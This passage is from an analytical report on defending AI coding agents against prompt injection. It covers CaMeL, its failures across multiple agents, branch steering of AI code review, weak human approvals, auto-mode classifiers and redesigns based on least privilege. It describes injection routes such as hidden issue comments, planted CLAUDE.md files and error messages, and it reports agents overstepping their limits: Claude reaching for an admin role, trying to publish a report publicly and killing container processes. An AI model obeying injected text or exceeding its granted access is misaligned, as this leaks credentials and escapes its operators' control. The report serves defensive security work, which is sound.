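The program protects against attacks on the agent's choice of actions. Nothing in the issue can add a step that deletes a branch. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls this property control-flow integrity. The tags and policies protect against attacks on the data, such as the changed address. Without a suitable policy, the agent would follow its program and still email the log to the stranger.

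### What CaMeL takes for granted

CaMeL treats the user's request, the system prompt and the output of some tools as trusted. If a developer pastes a stranger's text into her request, the privileged model will read it. It would also read an outsider's CLAUDE.md file if a harness put that file into the system prompt, so CaMeL alone wouldn't stop the config-file attacks on live pipelines. CaMeL also depends on the company writing the right policies and labelling its tools and data correctly.

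The interpreter must track every influence on a value, which is difficult. Suppose a program sets a variable to "not urgent" and changes it only if the issue mentions a crash. If the issue doesn't mention one, the variable keeps its original value, but the issue has still determined that value. According to Peters-Gill and colleagues, Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL's interpreter can miss this kind of influence and leave the value labelled as trusted. Better software could fix this flaw, but not a model's tendency to follow injected instructions.

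The guarantee also doesn't automatically extend to several agents working together. Peters-Gill and colleagues gave three agents CaMeL protection and asked them to send a colleague a summary of job applicants from a database that contained an injected instruction. The coordinating agent's quarantined model read the instruction while writing the summary, but its privileged model never saw it. The coordinating agent's program then put the summary into its request to the agent that sends messages. That agent treated the request as coming from its user, so its privileged model read the injected instruction and added a step that emailed the data to an outsider.

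A company could easily make this mistake by having a triage agent summarise issues and pass the summaries to an agent that writes fixes. Peters-Gill and colleagues repaired the flaw by sending instructions and data separately and having the interpreter reject any instruction that depends on a tool's output. In their benchmark, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and never with the repair. But the attacks were not adaptive, and GPT-5.5 resisted all of them without these protections.

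### The cost in completed tasks

CaMeL makes agents less useful. On 112 tasks about maintaining industrial equipment, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that it lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by an average of 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Their repair for groups of agents lowered the rate by another 3.2 points on average, but by less than one point for the two strongest models. Better models may therefore make the design more practical, although the trend is based on only five models.

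These figures don't include the effect of security policies, because the researchers didn't set any. Nikolaou and colleagues used policies when they ran CaMeL with Claude Haiku 4.5 on 97 tasks, such as managing email or booking travel, with no attack present. It completed 49. The policies blocked at least 17 of the others, and many of the rest failed because the model wrote a poor plan.

CaMeL's lowest task-completion result comes from *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a competing system. In its test, none of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 harmless tasks, compared with 59 for SecureClaw. The researchers had to adapt CaMeL's code to run it, and they had an interest in the outcome. The three tests also used different models or tasks, so they don't give a single figure for how much CaMeL reduces task completion.

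None of these tests involved software development, where the defence could well cause more failures. Most failures in Peters-Gill and colleagues' tests arose because the agent had to commit to a program before seeing any data. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) identifies an extreme case, in which the untrusted data itself specifies the steps to take. The privileged model can't plan such a task without reading the data, which would remove the protection. Much debugging is like this, because a developer who asks an agent to repair a failed build usually doesn't know what the repair involves until she reads the error message. Fu and colleagues' experiments showed that error messages are also a very effective place for an injection.

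### Tracking the flow of information

CaMeL's tags are a form of information-flow control, a much older idea in computer security. The system labels data as trusted or untrusted, and as public or private, and applies the same labels to anything derived from that data. It then blocks certain flows, such as private data going to a public place.

Labelling data as trusted or untrusted works poorly in an ordinary agent, because its model reads everything in one context and any part of that context might influence the next action. After the agent read one untrusted issue, the system would have to label every later action as untrusted. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a mathematical treatment of agents and information flow, observes that an ordinary agent couldn't meaningfully use an email function that checks labels, since the check would always fail. CaMeL avoids this problem by keeping untrusted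 text in separate variables. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) notes that existing methods of this kind make agents substantially slower, and that researchers still need principled rules for when to relax a label.

Recent projects vary in what they track. According to *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), Fides enforces labels for secrecy and trustworthiness while the agent runs, whereas Agent-Sentry checks whether untrusted sources influenced the details of a sensitive tool call. For a coding agent, a check like Agent-Sentry's could tell a branch name the developer typed from one that appeared in an issue.

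CaMeLoT, by Nikolaou and colleagues, instead checks the whole program before any of it runs. This lets it enforce rules about the order of steps, which are hard to express in CaMeL's policies because those check one tool call at a time. In a simulated security team, the rules required steps such as getting approval before disconnecting a machine. CaMeLoT caught all seven deliberately unsafe plans, while a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. The researchers had chosen rules that CaMeL wasn't built to enforce, so the result shows what the extra check adds, not how well CaMeL does what it was designed to do. A software company could use a similar rule to forbid releasing code before testing it.

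### Simpler designs

Many development tasks don't need a design as elaborate as CaMeL. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six designs, all based on the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger a consequential action. The software development examples in the table are invented.

| Design | Example | What injected text can still do |
|---|---|---|
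| Action selector: the model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Turn a request into one of five maintenance jobs | Nothing through the results; a malicious request can pick the wrong job |
| Plan, then execute: the agent fixes its list of tool calls before reading anything | Read an issue and post a summary to the team's chat | Change the summary |
| Map-reduce: a separate model reads each item and gives a restricted answer | Count how many issues report a crash | Change the answer for its own issue |
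| Dual model: one model plans, and another reads without tools | File an issue under the product version it mentions | Change the version |
| Code, then execute: the agent writes a program first, as in CaMeL | Email a log to the person handling an issue | Change values that no policy checks |
| Context minimisation: the system discards the user's text once it has served its purpose | Turn a visitor's question into a search of the documentation, then answer from the results alone | Influence the search |

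The first design is the safest for automatic jobs but the least flexible. In the safest option the paper considers for a full coding assistant, a quarantined model converts outside code and documentation into a strict description of the available functions, with method names limited to, for example, 30 characters. The conversion would probably remove any injection, but it would also remove the explanations and examples that make documentation useful.

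### When the output is a judgement

All these designs have trouble with code review, because the attacker may only want to change the review's conclusion. Suppose a developer asks a CaMeL agent to review a pull request and post the result. The program fetches the change, has the quarantined model look for faults and posts its answer. If a comment in the code leads the quarantined model to report that an obvious flaw is acceptable, the agent posts a wrong review even though it takes exactly the steps the developer asked for and leaks nothing.

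Tracking data doesn't help much when an agent reviews outsiders' pull requests, because honest and manipulated reviews both depend on an outsider's code and so get the same label. Limiting the agent's output to "approve" or "reject" doesn't help either, since the attacker only needs an approval. Processing each item separately works better when the items compete. In Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' example of an agent that screens job applicants, a malicious résumé can improve its own ranking but can't discredit the others. A malicious pull request can succeed without affecting any others, so separating them helps less.

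The danger grows if the program contains a step such as "merge the change if the review finds no faults". The attacker's text can then cause a merge without adding anything to the program. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this branch steering. It doesn't violate control-flow integrity, because the merge was already a permitted outcome. A rule requiring a review before any merge wouldn't stop it, since a review took place.

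*The LLMbda Calculus* studies a stronger guarantee, called noninterference, under which changes to untrusted data can't affect anything the system treats as trusted. If the company applied it to the decision to merge, an outsider couldn't manipulate that decision through the AI review. But the review couldn't influence the decision even when nobody had manipulated it, because a useful review depends on the code, which is untrusted. No guarantee about information flow can separate the code's legitimate influence on a reviewer from its illegitimate influence, because that requires judging the content, and the model might fail at that.

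The company therefore has to protect an agent's judgements by relying on the model's resistance and on checks that injected text can't influence, such as tests the outsider can't change. It can also limit the effect of a favourable verdict. If an AI reviewer can raise objections but a lack of objections doesn't count as approval, an attacker who suppresses them gains little, provided human reviewers don't become less careful when the AI finds nothing. Triage agents need the same caution, since some of the hidden attacks found on GitHub tried to forge their verdicts.

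## What companies are advised to do, and what the evidence supports

Governments and industry bodies mostly advise companies to assume that an agent will sometimes obey the wrong person, and to limit what it can do when that happens. The most detailed official advice is the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with cybersecurity agencies in the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. CISA (2026), one of the American agencies, announced it on 1 May. The agencies advise companies never to give an agent broad or unrestricted access, and to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Companies that let agents push code or change cloud services are arguably already exceeding those limits.

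The guidance contains more than a hundred recommendations but doesn't rank them or report any tests of them. Part of the reason, according to the agencies, is that methods for evaluating agents are so immature that reliably validating an agent's security is nearly impossible.

The Center for Internet Security has a much shorter list of recommendations: rules for employees' use of AI, staff training, inventories, penetration tests, least privilege (giving an agent only the permissions its task needs, and only while it needs them), and human approval before an AI tool runs code or makes a high-impact change. OWASP's *State of Agentic AI Security and Governance 2.01* covers regulation as well as threats. According to Help Net Security, it argues that companies can no longer leave AI safety and AI security to separate teams, because the permissions that let Replit's assistant delete a database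 by mistake would also let an attacker delete it on purpose.

These bodies largely agree, but they all apply the same conventional security principles, so their agreement adds little evidence that the measures work on agents. In the next table, "tested" means somebody compared results with and without the measure, or measured how well it catches dangerous actions. "Argued from design" means the measure should block an attack route because of how the system works, but nobody has published a direct measurement.

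| Measure | Evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory of agents | Recommended only | Stops nothing by itself |
| Short-lived, narrow cloud roles | Argued from design | A hijacked agent can use the role while it lasts |
| No secrets in jobs that outsiders can trigger | Partly tested | Indirect routes, such as shared caches |
| Instruction files only from trusted branches | Argued from design; a similar measure tested | Bad instructions that a maintainer merges |
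| Filtering hidden text by author | Argued from design; a cruder filter tested | Visible text |
| Limits on outbound traffic | Argued from design | Permitted sites that attackers can read |
| Human approval of each action | Tested, with poor results | Inattention |
| Logging | Recommended only | Hijacked agents can look normal |
| Replacing credentials after an incident | Argued from design | Missing one |

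### Knowing which agents exist

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend a registry in which every agent has its own identity, keys and permitted role. Companies should regularly compare the registry with the agents that are running. A separate identity lets a company cut off an agent without locking out the developer who uses it.

Nobody has shown that companies with a registry of agents suffer fewer attacks. A registry works as a control only if the company refuses credentials to any agent that isn't in it, as the agencies also recommend. An unregistered agent then stops working, and its owner has to come forward. Few companies may be close to enforcing this. Help Net Security cites an IBM figure that only 37% of organisations have a policy for detecting AI tools that employees use without approval.

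A cloud team can begin by listing each job in its workflow files that starts an agent, along with the event that triggers the job and the credentials it receives. This list won't include agents that run on developers' machines, often with the developers' own keys.

### Credentials that expire and do little

The agencies advise companies to replace permanent secrets with credentials that expire when the job ends. On GitHub, a job can send the cloud provider a signed statement of which repository and branch it is running from and receive a temporary role in exchange. The company then doesn't need to store a permanent cloud key in the repository.

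One easy mistake is to open the role to every job on the main branch. A job that starts when somebody files an issue also runs from the main branch, so the triage agent's job could use the role too if its workflow lets it request a signed statement. Companies can avoid this by tying the role to a named deployment environment that only the release job uses.

Giving a credential a short lifetime mainly protects against someone who copies it to use later. Somebody used Cline's publishing token eight days after the company thought it had revoked it. A token that expired with the release job would have been useless by then. But expiry gives no protection during the job, and an agent can delete a database in seconds. Limiting what an agent can do during the job requires a role with narrow permissions, which Cline's nightly token did not have.

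Deciding how narrow a role should be takes work, and companies shouldn't leave that decision to the agent. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an internal session in which an employee asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing. Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control of the cloud account, and an automatic check stopped it.

For agents that read issues filed by strangers, Nakibly and Babo recommend no secrets, no write access beyond what the task requires and no shell without a good reason. GitInject's result on keeping the checkout token off the disk is some direct evidence for this advice.

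A job can be dangerous even if it holds no valuable secret, as Cline's shared cache showed. A team reviewing a job that outsiders can trigger should therefore list everything the job can write that a more privileged job reads, including caches, uploaded files, comments and labels.

### Instruction files and outsiders' text

Loading instruction files only from the main branch should protect against an outsider's CLAUDE.md just as effectively as removing all Markdown files did in the GitInject tests. The remaining risk is that a maintainer merges a harmful instruction without noticing it, so instruction files need the same review as workflow files. A project can have GitHub require approval from particular people whenever either kind of file changes.

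Nakibly and Babo recommend removing hidden text from issues and comments if an outsider wrote it, and keeping it if one of the project's members or bots did. They didn't test this filter, but it would probably have removed 30 of the 43 attacks they found. Of those 30, 29 came from accounts with no association with the project, and one came from an account that no longer exists. Repository owners posted the other 13 in their own repositories, mostly to catch other people's agents, so a company whose agents work in other people's repositories should treat those owners as outsiders too.

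The filter is hard to apply to people whom GitHub lists only as past contributors. They wrote 299 of the 1,519 markers that projects use to direct their own agents, and the researchers confirmed that these people lead the projects. Removing contributors' text would disable about a fifth of the markers, but if the filter trusted all contributors, an attacker could qualify by getting a small fix merged. No attack in the study is known to have come from a past contributor, but attackers had no such filter to get around. A short list of trusted accounts would be safer than GitHub's label.

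None of this affects instructions in visible text. A triage agent has to read the visible part of a stranger's issue, so the company still has to limit what the agent can do afterwards.

### Where the agent can send data

An agent that can connect to only a few addresses can't send a stolen key straight to an attacker's server. The agencies recommend human approval for outbound connections, but many companies use a list of permitted addresses instead. There is little evidence from live tests, although a blocked connection stopped one GitInject attack.

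A permitted address is safe only if attackers can't read what arrives there. In the demonstration against Google's Antigravity editor, the agent sent code and Amazon keys to a service that Antigravity's default settings allowed, according to Help Net Security. Similarly, a rule that permits a cloud provider's storage address may permit every customer's storage, including the attacker's. Most coding agents also need GitHub, where anyone can read a public comment.

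The rules therefore have to cover accounts and repositories as well as addresses. Anthropic's automatic check looks up whether a push or pull request is going to a public, private or trusted repository. In one internal session, after a report failed to upload to a company drive, Claude tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. No attacker was involved, but the same rule would apply to a theft.

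Restricting traffic also takes continuing effort. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxes as safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability. Builds download packages from many places, and a developer whose builds keep failing may well ask for an exception that allows almost all traffic.

### Approving every action

Nearly all the guidance includes human approval, the measure with the most discouraging data. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those commands are probably harmless and should be approved, so the figure alone doesn't prove that users are careless.

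In a more informative experiment by Anthropic, a research company hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour was being measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it 13.6% of the time. The rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session, but only about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

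The experiment compared the testers with auto mode, in which a classifier checks the agent's actions and blocks those that look destructive or irreversible or that affect something outside the user's environment. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands, and the full results show that the testers would have added little to it.

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 |
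| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Using both would have caught 943 of the 1,053 commands, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for auto mode alone.

Anthropic was promoting auto mode when it published these results, and the testers worked in a test environment with nothing of their own at risk. A developer would probably look more carefully at a command that could delete her own database. But even if she caught dangerous commands at four times the testers' rate, she would still miss almost half of them.

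Many users also avoid permission prompts. Anthropic found that 62% of users had either used the mode that skips permission checks or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. A list of pre-approved commands can help an attacker, as in the Cursor flaw described earlier.

Independent research supports the same conclusion, though less precisely. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% often approved at least one type of agent action without looking closely. The sample wasn't representative, and for some developers the type of action may have been harmless. But the survey shows that a team can't assume developers who review code carefully also review agent actions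 carefully before approving them.

Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents approved actions without close review more often than those who didn't. Perhaps heavy users both hear about more incidents and approve more actions. Either way, the result isn't encouraging for companies that hope awareness training will make people read approval prompts.

Code review may also weaken over time. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found that reviewers' approval rate rose over time by 9.1 percentage points for GitHub Copilot's pull requests and by 3.8 points for those from Devin, another coding agent. Among people who reviewed several agents' work, the rate rose by about nine points for each of Copilot, Devin and Codex. This could reflect a change in the reviewers, but all three agents could also have improved over the same period.

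People reject proposals more often when they have a real decision to make. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it proposes, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. They presumably reject some plans as a matter of taste rather than danger, but the rejections show that they read the plans. A company could therefore drop approvals for routine commands and require them for a few actions, such as a production deployment or a change of permissions. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say the system's designers, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval.

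The weakness of approvals also affects Meta's Agents Rule of Two. Help Net Security describes the rule as a limit on Willison's lethal trifecta, under which an agent may run unsupervised with any two of the three properties but needs a human in the loop if it has all three. If that human clicks through fifty prompts an hour, the agent in effect has all three without supervision.

### Letting software do the approving

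The 89% figure for auto mode applies to dangerous commands in general, not to commands that an attacker has disguised. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems, attacked the classifier with synthetic examples on Anthropic's behalf. The classifier missed 12% of them before Anthropic improved it and 7% afterwards.

Anthropic also commissioned a prompt injection test from a third company, Trajectory Labs, with 72 scenarios and ten attempts at each. Auto mode stopped every attack on three Claude models. But without any safeguards, only 0.09% of attacks had succeeded, or about two in 2,160 attempts, so there were almost no successful attacks for auto mode to prevent.

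OpenAI's Codex provides better evidence that an automatic reviewer helps against injections. In the same test, attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.0% of the time with full access and 5.8% with Codex's automatic reviewer, a reduction of about 70%. However, the test included many browser tasks, and OpenAI has since released a new version of the reviewer.

An automatic reviewer is probably a better default than asking a tired developer for approval. The reviewer is a classifier and can still be wrong, so Anthropic itself recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

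### Logging and incident response

The agencies recommend recording agents' prompts, tool calls, decisions and privilege changes, and keeping the logs where the agents can't alter them. They also warn that a hijacked agent's records can look legitimate and that agents' logs are long and repetitive. Nobody has published a measurement of how often logs reveal an injection in time to stop it.

Logs are more clearly useful after an attack. The investigators at ambient-code and Cline had to rely on copies that happened to survive. A company should keep its own copy of the text the agent read, because an attacker can edit or delete the original. These copies should be private, since they may contain credentials.

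The failures at Cline and Trivy suggest an order of work after an incident:

1. Switch off the workflow, so that a second attempt can't start the agent.
2. List every credential the job could reach, and every credential held by jobs that read what it wrote.
3. Remove the attacker's access to the place where the new credentials will be stored. At Trivy, the attackers may have seen the new ones.
4. Revoke all the old credentials, then try to use each one. A test would have shown Cline that the exposed token still worked.
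5. Clear the caches, compare recent releases with the source code, and remove the planted text before switching the agent on again.

This takes hours even when it goes well, so the agencies' advice to rehearse it is sensible. Some companies also have legal deadlines. Help Net Security lists a four-hour window for major incidents under DORA, the EU's rules for financial firms, and a 24-hour early warning under NIS2, which covers essential and important sectors. The longer deadlines it lists for New York and California apply only to developers of frontier models.

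### Redesigning three agents

Suppose the cloud team at the hypothetical company uses agents for triage, code review and deployment in a public repository. The team set them up quickly, with whatever permissions made them work, and now wants to apply the measures above.

| Agent | Design | Reads | Holds | Can send |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | Before | Raw issues, including hidden text | A token that can push code; a shell; a cache shared with releases | Public comments; data to any web address |
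| Triage | After | Issues without outsiders' hidden text | A token that can only read the public repository | One label from a fixed list |
| Code reviewer | Before | Pull requests and the instruction files in them | A token that can approve and merge; a shell | Public comments; approvals; data to any web address |
| Code reviewer | After | The proposed change, with instruction files from the main branch | A token that can only read the public repository | Comments on the change |
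| Deployment | Before | Logs, tickets and other agents' summaries | A permanent administrator key | Commands to any cloud service; chat messages; data to any web address |
| Deployment | After | The approved version, test results and deployment errors | A role for one service that lasts an hour | A command to deploy that version or restore the previous one |

GitHub's permissions are too coarse for the new triage agent, because a token that can add labels can also post comments. The team therefore gives the model a read-only token and has it output the name of a label. A short script, whose token can add labels, checks that the name is on the list of allowed labels and applies the label. The script never passes the issue's text to a model, so instructions in that text can't make the script do anything else. A similar script posts the code reviewer's comments.

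Each agent's harness also needs a key to pay for the model. The team gives each agent its own key with a spending limit and keeps that key off the machine where the agent's tools run.

In the old design, a hidden comment like the one written to make Gemini CLI's agent leak its access token could have given the attacker a token that can push code. In the new design, the filter removes the comment. If the attacker puts the same instruction in visible text, the agent has no shell to carry it out, and its token can only read code that is already public. The attacker can still get the issue mislabelled, so the team makes sure that no label starts another agent or skips a check.

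The code reviewer could still call a flawed change safe. The new design only ensures that the change can't be merged on the reviewer's approval alone. A person also has to read the code, and the tests have to pass.

The deployment agent still reads error messages, where injections were most effective in the experiments by Fu and colleagues. A malicious error message could make the agent restore the previous version unnecessarily, which might cause an outage or bring back a bug. It couldn't make the agent deploy unapproved code or copy a customer database. A named person approves each deployment after reviewing a list of changes. Ordinary software generates that list because a hijacked agent could write a misleading summary.

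The redesign has drawbacks. The triage agent can no longer reproduce bugs or ask reporters for missing details. The team could move bug reproduction to a disposable machine with no credentials, but would have to build and maintain it. Deployments at night wait until somebody wakes up. Employees get a review in minutes, but first-time contributors have to wait for a maintainer to start one, and some will give up.

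### How much risk to accept

A company could reasonably decide not to do all of this. Attacks in hidden text are rare on GitHub, and newer models resist most known attacks. Agents also bring benefits. Anthropic says that auto mode users at its business customers produce about 25% more pull requests, although the keenest developers may have switched it on first, and pull requests don't measure value. In July the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) encouraged organisations to continue adopting AI to improve their cyber security, while warning about agents' privileges. Excessive restriction can also backfire. Gusto, a payroll software company, adopted auto mode because constant permission prompts were pushing its engineers to turn off the checks completely.

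The argument for restricting agents is that although most successful injections would cause only a wrong label or a strange comment, an attacker who stole a publishing token could reach millions of users. Prominent projects attract far more attacks than average ones. A narrow role also protects against the agent's own mistakes, which may be more common than attacks. In another of Anthropic's internal examples, auto mode stopped Claude from killing processes across about two thousand groups of containers and shutting down training jobs on hundreds of processors.

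A rough calculation helps to compare the measures. A measure is worthwhile if it costs less than the yearly chance of a serious attack, times the loss, times the share of that risk it removes. Suppose, using invented figures, that a serious attack would cost $5 million and each of two measures would halve the risk. Nobody knows the true probability of an attack for a given company.

| Measure | Yearly cost | Worthwhile if the yearly chance of an attack exceeds |
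|---|---|---|
| Take the write token away from the triage agent | $1,000 (one day's work) | 0.04%, or 1 in 2,500 |
| Have a maintainer check 50 outside pull requests a week, for five minutes each | About $21,700 (217 hours at $100) | 0.87%, or about 1 in 115 |

Removing unneeded permissions is therefore worthwhile for almost any company that runs such an agent, even one that thinks the threat is exaggerated. Checks that take people's time every week need a stronger reason, such as a popular product, a history of attacks or a credential the team can't remove from the job. For a company that ships software to millions of users, $5 million is probably too low, so the maintainer's five minutes would be worthwhile even if the chance of attack were much smaller.
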